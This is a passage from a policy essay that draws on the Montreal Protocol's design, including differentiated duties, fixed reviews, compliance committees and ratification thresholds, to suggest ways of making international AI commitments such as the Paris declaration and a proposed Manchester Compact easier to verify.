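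A treaty can give different countries different duties. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person could delay the Montreal Protocol's cuts by ten years. During the delay, a country of 50 million people using 0.1 kilograms each could triple its consumption, from 5,000 to 15,000 tonnes, without a breach. The committee also had to decide which countries counted as developing. An AI text could set heavier duties for parties whose companies own more than a certain number of advanced chips, so that most governments would owe only one short declaration a year. Companies near the threshold would then have a reason to stay just below it.

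**Companion decisions.** Governments can adopt targets first and settle the indicators in a separate decision. They did this for the Kunming-Montreal biodiversity targets, but some of the indicators still had no method three years later. The Montreal Protocol negotiators handled the problem better in 1987. They put the weights for ozone-depleting chemicals in the protocol's annex and arranged to revise them as the science improved. One weight was still unknown, so they marked it "to be determined" and set the others without waiting for it.

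Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) propose two tracks in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. A core group of countries with advanced AI industries, joined by the leading companies, would deal with the most capable systems, while a wider group would discuss AI in the public interest. Officials would meet between summits to track earlier promises. Everyone outside the core group would lose influence, since the core group would also choose the summit hosts.

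The ozone agreement grew from a core group into a universal one, and now has 198 parties. It had two strong inducements, a ban on parties importing the listed chemicals from countries outside the protocol and, from 1990, the fund. Without anything similar, an AI core group might face a rival group instead of growing. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip supply chains, has 24 signatories. Several participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe feared that the two initiatives would deepen the division.

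**A fixed review.** From 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had to reassess their controls at least every four years, after expert panels had reported. They could then tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority accounted for at least half of consumption, and the new limits also bound parties that had voted against them. At the first review, they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. The protocol's original 50 per cent cut in CFCs would also take effect automatically unless a large majority voted to stop it. Few governments would give up their veto in this way over AI, but a review date alone would be much easier to accept.

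**A body that measures.** Montreal's committee was small and cheap. It was weak on data quality, which did little harm because few factories made CFCs. The same weakness would do more harm in AI, where most of the dispute is over the quality of tests. Victor also found that because the cuts were strict, governments that doubted they could comply were reluctant to accept a stronger procedure. Drafters of AI commitments may therefore find it easier to appoint a body to judge modest duties, such as publishing on time, than demanding ones.

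### Rewriting one promise

Signatories of the Paris declaration of November 2026, which France titled the Paris Call, agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format", in the Dutch government's copy, and to create a shared repository, which "could encompass" things like risk assessments and stress-test results. Here is an invented version that answers all six questions:

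> When a company releases an AI model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, each signatory that has tested the model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control will publish the results within 30 days. A signatory that releases such a model without testing it will publish a statement saying so. Signatories will use the annexed template and a repository that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science runs. A signatory may withhold a result if it publishes the subject of the test and its reason for withholding the result, and shows the result to the Network in confidence. Every March from 2028, the Network will list who published on time, who was late and who published nothing.

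The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above the computing threshold poses systemic risk. The Paris declaration already mentions the Network, a group of government bodies that test AI, as a way to make results more comparable.

The last column of the table is guesswork based on each signatory's business and interests.

| Question | Paris declaration | What the new clause adds | Who might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
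| Who? | "We" | Whoever tested the model, and its developer | Probably nobody, since signatories that neither test nor build such models owe nothing |
| What act? | Publishing findings | A statement if there were no tests | Developers that test little |
| How much? | What is "non-sensitive" | Every result on three named risks | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which now choose what to show |
| By when? | No date | 30 days after release | Smaller developers such as Cohere or Mistral AI, if they lack the staff |
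| Reported to whom? | A repository with no operator | The Network | Governments that would have to pay for it |
| Judged by whom? | Nobody | The Network, with access to withheld results | Companies with trade secrets, and governments such as Canada and France whose own tests may touch on national security |

Requiring companies to show withheld results to the Network would probably lose the most signatures. Drafters could move that duty to an opt-in annex and keep the others in the main text. Every signatory would then have to list what it had withheld, and the public could see which companies let the Network check those results.

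The clause requires no new tests, so it makes the promise much easier to check while asking companies to do little more than they do now. But if a company ran 45 tests, published 34 results and listed six as withheld, nobody would know about the other five unless an employee reported them. The whistleblower channels that governments promise elsewhere in the declaration would help. Requiring companies to register tests in advance, as medical researchers do with trials, would help more, but testers often invent new tests as they learn what a model can do. The clause also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Including them would cover some of the most capable systems, but the companies that have them would probably not sign.

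### The institution in the Call for Control

The Call for Control proposes an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, according to the text on the Finnish president's website. The Vienna negotiators built something similar, a standing forum that can adopt rules later, but the Call sets no date for a decision. Few signatories would probably withdraw if it added one.

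The Vienna Convention needed 20 ratifications to take effect, and leaders of 20 countries had signed the Call when Finland published it. The Montreal Protocol had a more useful condition. It needed only 11 ratifications, but those countries had to account for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A two-thirds rule for AI computing would therefore protect other countries from being bound while most of the activity continued outside the agreement, but it would also give the United States a veto over whether the agreement took effect.

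### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

According to Stanciuc, the panel's preliminary report describes a gap between what AI can do and the science that governments would need to write good rules. If so, risk thresholds fixed in a text today would soon be outdated, which is a reason to include review dates and revisable annexes.

The panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. That limits the panel's ability to act as a judge, but it could still measure compliance. One of its planned briefs, on the effectiveness of governance instruments, could record which governments and companies had done what they promised by the dates they accepted, without recommending anything. Some member states might find even that too political, since the record would name those governments and companies.

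The Global Dialogue has a less secure mandate than the panel, which has a three-year term. The General Assembly has mandated the Dialogue only through its second session, in New York in May 2027. That session coincides with the review of the Global Digital Compact, so governments will have a fixed date and a text to revise. They could restore some of the numbers that were dropped from the Compact in 2024, or at least give the Dialogue a permanent task, such as receiving the panel's findings on compliance.

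### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham hopes to broker a global AI agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails, some of which would be much easier to check than others.

One guardrail is that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. This could become a firm duty if the Compact named the experts and gave them a right of access. Another is that developers are open about risks and "quick to report incidents", which would need a deadline in days and a named recipient. Nobody can yet certify the third, that AI does what people want and that they can step in when it goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable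 systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The last guardrail is that the public can be confident AI is a force for good. A survey could measure that confidence but not whether it is justified.

The G20 works by consensus, so Underdal's law applies in full, and its members include the United States, China and India. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. A text that all three accept would probably contain only the softer guardrails. Britain could add an opt-in annex on access and incident reports, with a date for reviewing it. The Toronto researchers already score G20 promises every year, so the Compact would at least be measured.

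The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. It has the expertise to judge compliance with them, but it is part of the British government, so China might not accept its judgments, and it relies on companies to give it access. An international network of such institutes would be easier to accept but would act more slowly.

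Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Yet Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting international agreement on AI regulation ahead of a British AI law. The ozone talks suggest pursuing both at once, since the threat of regulation at home was one of the reasons DuPont came to want international rules.
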